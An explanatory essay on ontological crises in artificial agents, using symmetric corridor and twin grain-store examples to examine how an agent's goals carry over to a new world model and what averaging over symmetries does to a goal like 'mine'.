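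In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc used this particular divergence, which gives a different answer if p and q trade places. Reversing it, so that the simulation counts as the true distribution, would make D infinite for every possible map. This is because a left move can end at any of four places in the new corridor but only three in the old one, so no simulation by way of the old corridor gets every left move exactly right. De Blanc could still have used other measures. Another reader thought that any specific algorithm was premature, and de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

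### Two equally good maps

The method works in this corridor partly because the two ends differ. De Blanc holds the robot's actions and readings fixed, and turning the corridor round would swap left with right in both, so the turn doesn't count as a symmetry here.

Now suppose that a robot has no sense of left and right. It can move outward, to the nearer end, or inward. Moving inward takes it from an end to the next place, or from one inner place across the middle to the other. Its sensor shows only whether it is at an end.

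| Action | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Inward | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Swapping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 preserves every action and reading. Suppose the robot's goal is to stand at "my end", which its old model lists as place 4, and it adopts a new model with the same structure and places labelled a, b, c and d. One perfect map sends d to 4, and another sends a to 4. Both bring de Blanc's total to zero, but the robot would go to d under the first map and to a, at the opposite end, under the second.

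The same thing happens when no map is perfect. The following proof doesn't come from the literature. Let P be the matrix of a symmetry of the new model. The symmetry preserves actions, so P T₁(x) = T₁(x) P for every action x, and it preserves readings, so A₁ P = A₁. Now replace the best pair of maps, φ and ψ, with φP and P⁻¹ψ.

- **New model's moves.** The simulation becomes P⁻¹ψ T₀(x) φP, and T₁(x) equals P⁻¹ T₁(x) P. Both sides of the comparison have their rows and columns rearranged in the same way, so the divergence stays the same.
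- **New model's readings.** A₀ φ becomes A₀ φP, and A₁ equals A₁ P, so again both sides change in the same way.
- **Old model's moves.** φP T₁(x) P⁻¹ψ equals φ T₁(x) ψ, so nothing changes.
- **Old model's readings.** A₁ P⁻¹ψ equals A₁ ψ, so nothing changes.

The new pair therefore has the same total as the old one, and is also a best pair.

The tie is harmless if φP and φ are the same map. Suppose the robot's old model had only two places, "end" and "middle", and the new model is the corridor of four. The best φ sends both new ends to "end", since any other map would predict some readings wrongly. Swapping the ends doesn't change this map, and "stand at the end" becomes "stand at either end". The robot hadn't distinguished the two ends, so its old goal gave it no reason to prefer one.

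When the maps differ, the choice between them depends only on the search. If its random starting values treat all states alike, both maps are equally likely, and the best of ten runs may score best only because of a rounding error. Half of all robots with the goal "my end" would then go to the wrong end, and nothing there would reveal the mistake to them.

### Two requirements that conflict

De Blanc's first two requirements contradict each other for any model with a symmetry that moves at least one state, so a better search wouldn't help. This argument isn't from the literature either.

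1. Take two copies of such a model, one as the old model and one as the new, and suppose that some rule satisfies both requirements. By requirement 2, its map φ is one to one.
2. Let σ be the symmetry. Relabel the new model by giving each state s the label σ(s). By requirement 1, labels are irrelevant, so the rule must match the same states as before. The state that now has the label σ(s) must go wherever φ used to send s.
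3. Because σ is a symmetry, the relabelled model has exactly the same tables as before. The rule has the same information to work with, so it must give the same φ.
4. Therefore φ(σ(s)) = φ(s) for every state s. If σ moves s, then φ sends two different states to the same place and isn't one to one, which contradicts step 1.

The argument uses only the new model's symmetry, so it still holds if the old model is very similar to the new one but not an exact copy. φ still has to treat s and σ(s) alike, and requirement 3 still fails. De Blanc's search avoids the contradiction only by picking one of the isomorphisms at random, which breaks requirement 1.

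Structure determines the whole set of best maps. But unlike the choice of which square root of −1 to call i, the choice of map matters, because it decides where the robot goes. A designer could average the tied translations, which would give each end a value of one half, or break the symmetry. For example, if the sensor responded to a lamp at one end, swapping the ends would change the readings, and only one map would be perfect.

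Thomas Colthurst, who responded to de Blanc's paper in 2013, thinks that an agent shouldn't normally have to search for a map, because the evidence that makes it adopt a new model will usually suggest how that model relates to the old one. For example, special relativity limited velocities to the speed of light and also explained how to combine velocities under the new rules.

If the ends match, no experiment could connect the models in this way, because each end gives the same readings after any series of actions. But a record of how the robot built its new model could connect them. If the robot started from the old model and added places in the middle, it knows which old end each new end came from. Such a record is not part of either model's structure, so using it means giving up requirement 1. That seems reasonable, since a history of this kind also made one of two matching stores Ana's.

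### Preferences about preferences

Colthurst's main objection is that φ can produce a utility function that fits the agent's goal poorly. Suppose an agent wants to go as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, so that position x has utility x. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, utility rises in steps, and the agent has no reason to move from position 40 to position 49. A utility function that rose steadily along the line would fit its goal better.

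Colthurst therefore gives the agent preferences about preferences, expressed as a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The agent picks the most probable function whose average over all the new states that match an old state equals the old state's utility. In the example, x/10 − 0.45 is a smooth function that meets this condition. One reader replied that de Blanc's φ can already produce gradual slopes because it works with probabilities. In the last column of the corridor table, for example, the middle place gets about 2.5.

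Colthurst suggests that the distribution could favour smooth functions, functions that a short and fast program can compute, or functions that respect the symmetries of the model. The preference for symmetry can't resolve the tie if φ is one to one, because each old state then matches a single new state and Colthurst's own condition fixes every new utility. The map that the search found determines which end gets 1 and which gets 0.

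A designer could relax the condition and let symmetry give the two ends equal value, but the robot would then have no reason to look for its own end. This is the right result for a goal that should never have favoured one end, but it removes the point of "my end". Colthurst accepts that mathematics won't settle such matters, and says that the robot's designer must give it both a good utility function and good preferences about how to extend that function.

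### Never leaving the first model

Another response to de Blanc is that a well-designed agent would never have an ontological crisis. Its first model could be a probability distribution over every world that some very general language, such as a programming language, can describe, rather than a single corridor. Classical physics would be one program and quantum physics another. New evidence would shift the agent's confidence from one program to the other without replacing the language, so a utility function defined on all programs would still apply.

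This moves the problem to the person who writes the utility function, who must say in advance what counts as success in every program. *Ontology identification* discusses an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make diamonds. Even this simple goal is hard to specify, because a designer who defines diamond in terms of carbon atoms must also say how to find diamond in a model made of smaller particles. The agent would never be confused about its utility function, but the function might no longer pick out what the designer meant.

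*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes an intermediate approach, in which the agent first learns a model and then looks for the part that fits a description in its goal. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" works if the agent can find John Smith in its model. The paper includes the caveat that a description may fit nothing. The opposite problem arises in a symmetrical corridor, where a description that fits one end also fits the other.

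The rich language doesn't remove that problem. Two programs can describe the same symmetrical corridor but list its ends in opposite orders, and no reading will be evidence for one program over the other. If the utility function rewards standing at the end listed last, the robot can identify that end in each program but can never learn which end of the corridor to go to.

### Goals that translate reliably

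*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more exact account of what an agent can count on carrying over to a new model. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that they are independent once its value is known. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if each observation alone determines her variable.

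The condition is sufficient because anything that both observations reveal is part of the connection between them, so Bob's variable has to include it too. It is necessary because Bob could use one of the observations as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable would then have to be a function of that observation.

Temperature is one of their examples. Two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium each reveal its temperature and have nothing else in common. This is encouraging for the agent in de Blanc's paper that tries to keep a region at a certain temperature and then learns quantum physics. The guarantee covers only observations on which the old and new models agree, though it tolerates small errors. "My end" fails the test because the robot could get the same readings at either end, so no observation determines which end it is at.

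*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example in which it helps to assume symmetry. A robot hand and a button are on a grid of four squares. An evaluator wants the robot to press the button but watches from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one. When the hand is beside the button, she considers that state and its upside-down mirror image equally likely. Adding 1 to the reward for pressing in one of these states and subtracting 1 in the other therefore leaves her feedback unchanged, so we can't tell from it which reward function is hers. Assuming that mirrored states have equal rewards removes this ambiguity.

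Lang and Forré can make that assumption because their evaluator gives the same result whichever way up the scene is. Orientation does matter for a robot whose goal is its own end of the corridor, so the same assumption would give it a definite goal, but the wrong one.

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) suggests treating a simplified model as limited evidence, and connects this to ontological crises. When the simpler model supports a claim, an agent might double the claim's odds, for example from 2:1 to 4:1, rather than accept it as certain, and cap the model's total influence. The robot could use its old utility function in this way, as a fallible guide to what its designers wanted. But it can't use "place 4 is good" to choose between the new ends until it knows which of them is place 4.

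All these methods also assume that the agent knows which part of the new model is itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that many AI agents may have indexical goals, which count as achieved only if that particular agent achieves them. How such an agent tries to preserve its goal depends on which AI entities it counts as part of itself. De Blanc's corridor contains one robot, so his map only has to put that robot in the right place. If a new model contains two robots, and a symmetry that preserves actions and readings swaps them, there are again two equally good maps, which differ in which robot the goal belongs to.

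## Two indistinguishable storehouses: what averaging over symmetries does to "mine"

In the symmetrical corridor, de Blanc's method found two equally good maps, and which end the robot walked to depended on chance. A designer could avoid this by giving both maps equal weight, but that can turn a selfish goal into a different goal, as an example with two grain stores shows.

Suppose Ana and her twin each own a store, and Ana has to decide where to send grain using only a ledger. The ledger and the calculations about it don't come from the literature. Each outcome in the ledger is a pair of numbers, (a, b), giving the sacks in the two stores. In the original ledger, a tag marks the first column as "mine", so Ana gives (a, b) a utility of a. A clerk then copies the ledger without the tag. The new ledger has the same outcomes and the same orders that Ana can place, but the clerk could have put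 either column first. Swapping the columns, along with the orders that go with them, leaves the new ledger's structure unchanged.

### Why both stores must count alike

Ana needs a rule for carrying her utility function over to the new ledger. Following de Blanc's first requirement, we assume that the rule ignores labels, so renaming an outcome never changes its utility. We call the utility function that the rule produces V.

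1. Rename every outcome by swapping its two numbers. The outcome that used to be called (a, b) is now called (b, a).
2. The new ledger treats its columns alike, so it has exactly the same structure after the renaming. The rule has the same information to work with and produces the same V. The renamed outcome therefore has utility V(b, a).
3. Under its old name, this outcome had utility V(a, b), and renaming must not change that.
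4. Therefore V(a, b) = V(b, a).

As in the corridor, only the new model's symmetry matters, so leaving out a single word is enough, even if the rest of the model stays the same. This proof goes further by covering every possible rule, including those that don't match new states with old ones. Ana could try copying her utilities across column by column, but that relies on a fact about labels, namely that the clerk kept the columns in order.

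Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a similar result about rankings. Suppose three football teams finish level on points. The first beat the second by two goals, the second beat the third by two, the third beat the first by two, and all three had identical results against everyone else. Moving each team into the next one's place leaves the record of matches unchanged. If a rule that ignores names ranked the first team above the second, it would also have to rank the second above the third and the third above the first, which is impossible. So no such rule can produce a complete ranking from the record alone, and real leagues end up drawing lots. Unlike the league's ranking, a utility function can give two outcomes the same value, so Ana can still have a translated goal, but it has to treat the two stores alike.

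### The orbit average

The obvious way to make a utility function treat the stores alike is to average it over the symmetries of the model. If G is the set of symmetries and |G| is how many there are, the orbit average of U is

U*(s) = (1/|G|) Σ U(gs), summing over every g in G

The ledger has two symmetries, leaving the columns alone and swapping them, so

U*(a, b) = ½[U(a, b) + U(b, a)]

Ana's original utility was a, so her new one is (a + b)/2. She now wants as much grain as possible and doesn't mind where it goes. We can see what she has lost by splitting her old utility into two parts:

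a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

Swapping the columns leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the sign of the second, so averaging keeps only the first. The second part contained everything that set Ana's interests against her twin's. Losing it would have done no harm in the matching rooms, where the symmetry of the whole history kept a equal to b, but the ledger allows outcomes in which the stores hold different amounts.

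The change is more striking if each extra sack is worth less to Ana than the last. Suppose her original utility is √a. With the tag in place, four sacks in her own store score 2, two sacks in each store score 1.41, and four sacks in her twin's store score 0, so she prefers to have all four. After averaging, the scores are

(4, 0): (√4 + √0)/2 = 1

(2, 2): (√2 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.41

She now prefers equal shares, although her original goal gave no weight to her twin. The preference is strong. One sack in each store scores 1, the same as four sacks in one store, so she would let almost half the grain rot to have the rest shared equally.

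Other selfish goals change in other directions.

| Ana's original goal | Original utility | Orbit average | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many sacks as possible in my store | a | (a + b)/2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, but each extra sack matters less | √a | (√a + √b)/2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| At least three sacks in my store | 1 if a ≥ 3, otherwise 0 | half the number of stores with three or more | 0.5 | 0 |
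| As far ahead of my twin as possible | a − b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana needs at least three sacks, averaging makes her prefer unequal shares, because two sacks in each store would leave both stores short. Averaging leaves her with no preferences at all if she instead wants to be ahead of her twin.

The first two goals rank outcomes the same way when there is no risk, by how much grain is in Ana's store. They differ only over gambles. For example, only the second ranks two sacks for certain above an even chance of four or none. After averaging, they also differ when there is no risk, because the first ranks (4, 0) and (2, 2) equally and the second ranks (2, 2) higher. Averaging has turned Ana's caution about gambling with her own grain into a preference for dividing grain equally between two people.

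Researchers who build neural networks to respect symmetries have met the same limit. They call a function f equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output to match, so that f(gx) = g f(x). If g leaves the input x unchanged, then g f(x) = f(gx) = f(x), so g leaves the output unchanged as well. In *Finding Symmetry-Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020) trained one such network to deform a rectangle into a square and another to deform a square into a rectangle. The first learned quickly, but the second never succeeded and gave equal weight to the rectangle's two orientations. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, say that equivariant networks cannot break the symmetry of an individual input. The output can even be more symmetrical than the input, which is the subject of *Reducing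 Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026). In the tasks that Chlon and Chlon (2026) consider in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, the right answer is itself symmetrical, just as a molecule's energy stays the same when we rotate it. They explain that averaging a model over the symmetries of such a task never makes its predictions worse, though the average may need a larger model. But the right answer for Ana depends on which store is hers, so averaging can replace it with a wrong one.

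### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Economists know the orbit average from an argument about justice. William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953 each proposed judging a distribution of income from the standpoint of someone who knows what all the incomes are but not which one will be hers. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs the argument. If the observer gives herself an equal chance of being each of n people, and u is her utility function for income, the value of a distribution x is

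w(x) = (1/n) Σ u(xᵢ)

With two people, this is ½[u(a) + u(b)], the same as the orbit average. Mongin points out that if each extra pound is worth less than the last, equal incomes automatically score highest on the formula, just as equal stores did for Ana.

In 1955 Harsanyi added that the observer should also not know her own tastes, and should judge each position by the tastes of the person who occupies it. This matters when one person loves risk and another hates it, but Ana and her twin have the same tastes, so the addition doesn't change the answer.

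Harsanyi's defence of equal chances moves from impartiality to ignorance, then from ignorance to equal probabilities, and Mongin finds neither step compelling. The second relies on the much-criticised principle that someone with no information should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Equal weights have better support in the ledger case. Suppose the translated goal is a weighted sum, p × u(a) + (1 − p) × u(b). Unless u gives every amount the same value, this sum can treat (a, b) and (b, a) alike only if p is one half. Ana can therefore derive equal weights from the symmetry, without assuming that ignorance justifies them.

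But the symmetry doesn't require a weighted sum. The rules "fill the emptier store" and "fill the fuller store" each give (a, b) and (b, a) the same value. Even someone who starts from expected utilities has alternatives to a weighted sum. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) discusses an objection like one that Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Suppose that four sacks must all go to one store, and that a store's owner gets utility √a from a sacks. Sending the sacks to one store outright and tossing a coin to choose the store both have an orbit average of 1. But the coin gives both owners a chance, which many people would call fairer.

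Grant and colleagues' method allows an observer to prefer the coin. She works out each person's expected utility, applies a function with diminishing returns to it, and then averages the results. If that function is another square root, sending the sacks outright scores (√2 + √0)/2, or about 0.71. With the coin, each owner has an expected utility of 1, so the score is (√1 + √1)/2 = 1. This method also treats the two stores alike, so ignoring labels doesn't commit Ana to the orbit average, and she would need a further reason to choose it.

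Ana also differs from the impartial observer because she never set out to be impartial. In Mongin's account of Vickrey, each person has two rankings. Her actual preference depends only on her own income, and her moral preference is the one she forms by imagining that she doesn't know her position. She can work out that equal shares would be best from an impartial standpoint and still want more for herself. Averaging replaces Ana's actual preference with the moral one solely because of a clerk's omission, without any argument for generosity.

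It is also unclear whether the result counts as moral. Mongin objects that Vickrey's observer still uses her own preferences, so she isn't detached enough from her own point of view. The same objection applies to Ana's averaged goal, since it has her value her twin's grain only because that grain might have been hers.

### Adding the owner to the model

Ana can avoid all this by recording which owner she is. Add a third entry, m, to each outcome, with the value 1 if she owns the first store and 2 if she owns the second. Her goal is now

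W(a, b, m) = a if m = 1, and b if m = 2

When the columns trade places, the marker has to move with them, so that (a, b, 1) becomes (b, a, 2).

| Outcome | Sacks in the marked owner's store | After the swap | Sacks in the marked owner's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) | 3 | (0, 3, 2) | 3 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 0 | (0, 3, 1) | 0 |

The swap never changes the amount in the marked owner's store, so W is invariant, as "fill the marked store" is in the centred states of the rectangle. Averaging therefore leaves W unchanged.

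Feys gives an abstract example that fits ownership well, although he doesn't use it that way. It has four players, a, b, c and d, and the only symmetry apart from leaving everyone in place swaps a with b and c with d. This symmetry preserves the grouping {a, c}, {b, d}, because the two groups trade places. If a and b are the two women, and c and d are their stores, no rule that ignores labels can single out one of the stores, but such a rule can still match each store to its owner. This requires ownership to be part of the model's structure. Otherwise, swapping the stores alone would also be a symmetry, and it would break up the pairs.

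Goel, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking*, use the same device in a general form. They start with a network h that respects a large group of symmetries and give it an extra input, v, which the symmetries also move:

h(gx, gv) = g h(x, v)

Once v is fixed, the network has to respect only the symmetries that leave v unchanged. For example, a network that treats all directions in space alike can take an axis as an extra input. With that axis fixed, it has to respect only the rotations and reflections that keep the axis in place. For Ana, v is the marker. Fixing it at 1 turns W back into a, her original goal. She no longer has to respect the swap, because it would move the marker.

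The marker gives "my store" a meaning, but it doesn't tell Ana which value of m is correct. If she thinks m = 1 has probability p, and each sack is worth 1 to her, the expected utility of (a, b) is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

When p is one half, this is the orbit average again. An Ana whose goal has been averaged and an Ana who has only forgotten which store is hers will make the same choice from the ledger, but they differ in how much they would give to find out which store is hers. Suppose each can send three sacks to either store, and the clerk offers to look up the deeds first. The forgetful Ana expects 1.5 sacks without the deeds and 3 with them, so she should give up to 1.5 sacks for the lookup. The Ana with the averaged goal scores 1.5 whatever the deeds say, so she should give nothing.

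*Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) reports a corresponding result for neural networks. A network whose output never depends on an object's orientation behaves as if it had no information about the orientation, and it can't use that information even when someone supplies it. Averaging likewise keeps Ana permanently ignorant of which storehouse is hers.

### A sensor on one store

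A sensor can distinguish the two stores, just as a marker can. Suppose a dial beside Ana's bed is wired to her store and shows how many sacks it holds. Both ledgers record the dial's reading for each outcome, which is 3 in (3, 0) and 0 in (0, 3). Swapping the columns would now give the wrong readings, so the swap isn't a symmetry and the proof fails at its second step. Ana can then translate "my store" as "the store wired to my dial".

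A dial that shows the total, a + b, doesn't help, because it reads 3 in both outcomes and the swap remains a symmetry. The wire also has to have been there before the tag disappeared. If an engineer later connects a dial to one of the stores without knowing whose it is, Ana can tell the stores apart but still can't tell which one her old goal was about.

Ana's twin may have a dial of her own, connected to her own store. The world is then symmetrical again, under a half-turn that swaps the women, the stores and the dials. This doesn't affect Ana's goal, because her ledger lists the readings on her dial, not her twin's. The dial marks her as the owner without a separate entry for m, but it is as fallible as pointing. If someone moves the wire to the other store during the night, she will go on filling "the store on my dial", which will be the wrong one.

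### One delivery, several methods

Without a marker or a sensor, Ana has to handle the tie in some other way. Feys lists four options for dealing with tied players: leave some ties unbroken, rely on the players' identities, choose at random, or use outside information. The marker and the sensor are examples of the fourth. The other three have counterparts for goals, which we can compare by letting Ana choose between sending three sacks to either store and sending one sack to each. With the tag in place, she would have chosen three for her own store.

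| Method | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | Ana chooses | Her own store gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, original utility a | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | (3, 0) or (0, 3) | 3 or 0 |
| Averaging, original utility √a | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Treating the first column as "mine" | 3 | 0 | 1 | (3, 0) | 3 or 0 |
| Tossing a coin for the column, heads | 3 | 0 | 1 | (3, 0) | 3 or 0 |
| Tossing a coin for the column, tails | 0 | 3 | 1 | (0, 3) | 3 or 0 |
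| Acting only where both translations agree | unranked | unranked | unranked | any of the three | 3, 0 or 1 |
| Declaring the goal undefined | no score | no score | no score | nothing | 0 |

Treating the first column as "mine" gives Ana a definite goal of the right form, since it concerns only one store. But which store that is depends on the order in which the clerk happened to copy the columns. If he reversed them, she will send every future delivery to her twin as confidently as if she were right.

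A coin toss removes the dependence on the clerk. No equivariant function can break a symmetry, but a random choice can do so without favouring either side, because its probabilities are symmetrical. Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, use this to let networks produce outputs less symmetrical than their inputs. But the coin gives Ana only an even chance of the right goal. If her utility is √a and she thinks each store equally likely to be hers, tossing the coin has an expected utility of 0.87, while sending one sack to each store has a utility of 1. More generally, by her own estimate the coin can never do better than averaging, because when averaging she could choose any delivery the coin might lead her to.

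How often she tosses the coin also matters. If she tosses once and keeps to the result, after 100 deliveries her store has either 300 sacks or none. If she tosses before each delivery, it will have about 150. A cautious Ana should prefer the second plan, though it means switching between the two stores from day to day.

She could instead keep both translations and prefer one outcome to another only if at least one translation ranks it higher and neither ranks it lower. This fits the symmetry, because the swap turns each translation into the other and leaves the pair unchanged. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) makes the same point about functions that return a set of answers, where the whole set can respect a symmetry that each answer breaks. The method doesn't depend on how much Ana values an extra sack, so it can't turn her caution into a taste for equality. It still gives some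 guidance, since both translations rank (2, 2) above (1, 1), and both rank having some grain in each store above having none in either.

Unfortunately, her rule doesn't rank the options in the delivery she actually faces. The translations disagree about every pair of them, because each option that gains grain for one store loses it for the other. Following the rule can also leave her worse off. Suppose she has (3, 1) and someone offers her (1, 2) in exchange. The translations disagree, so her rule lets her accept. Then someone offers her (3, 0) for (1, 2), and the translations disagree again. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with (3, 0), which one translation ranks below her original (3, 1) and neither ranks above it. She can avoid this by refusing any exchange that her rule doesn't favour, but then the outcome depends on where she happened to start.

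Declaring the goal undefined goes too far, because Ana could no longer say that two sacks in each store are better than one, even though that is true whichever store is hers. But it makes the loss obvious. The averaged goal and the arbitrary one both still produce definite scores, so she might never notice that anything had gone wrong. With no score, she would have a reason to stop the cart and ask the clerk for the old ledger.

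The best method therefore depends on whether there is a fact to find out about which store is Ana's. If no deed, memory or wire ever connected her to one store, the tag was only a label, and a goal that treats the stores alike loses nothing she had reason to care about. But if one of the stores is hers, she should keep the marker in her model and treat its value as unknown. If the clerk can tell her by morning which store is hers, she can leave the grain on the cart until then. If the grain will spoil overnight and her utility is √a, she should send one sack to each store and still see the clerk before the next delivery.
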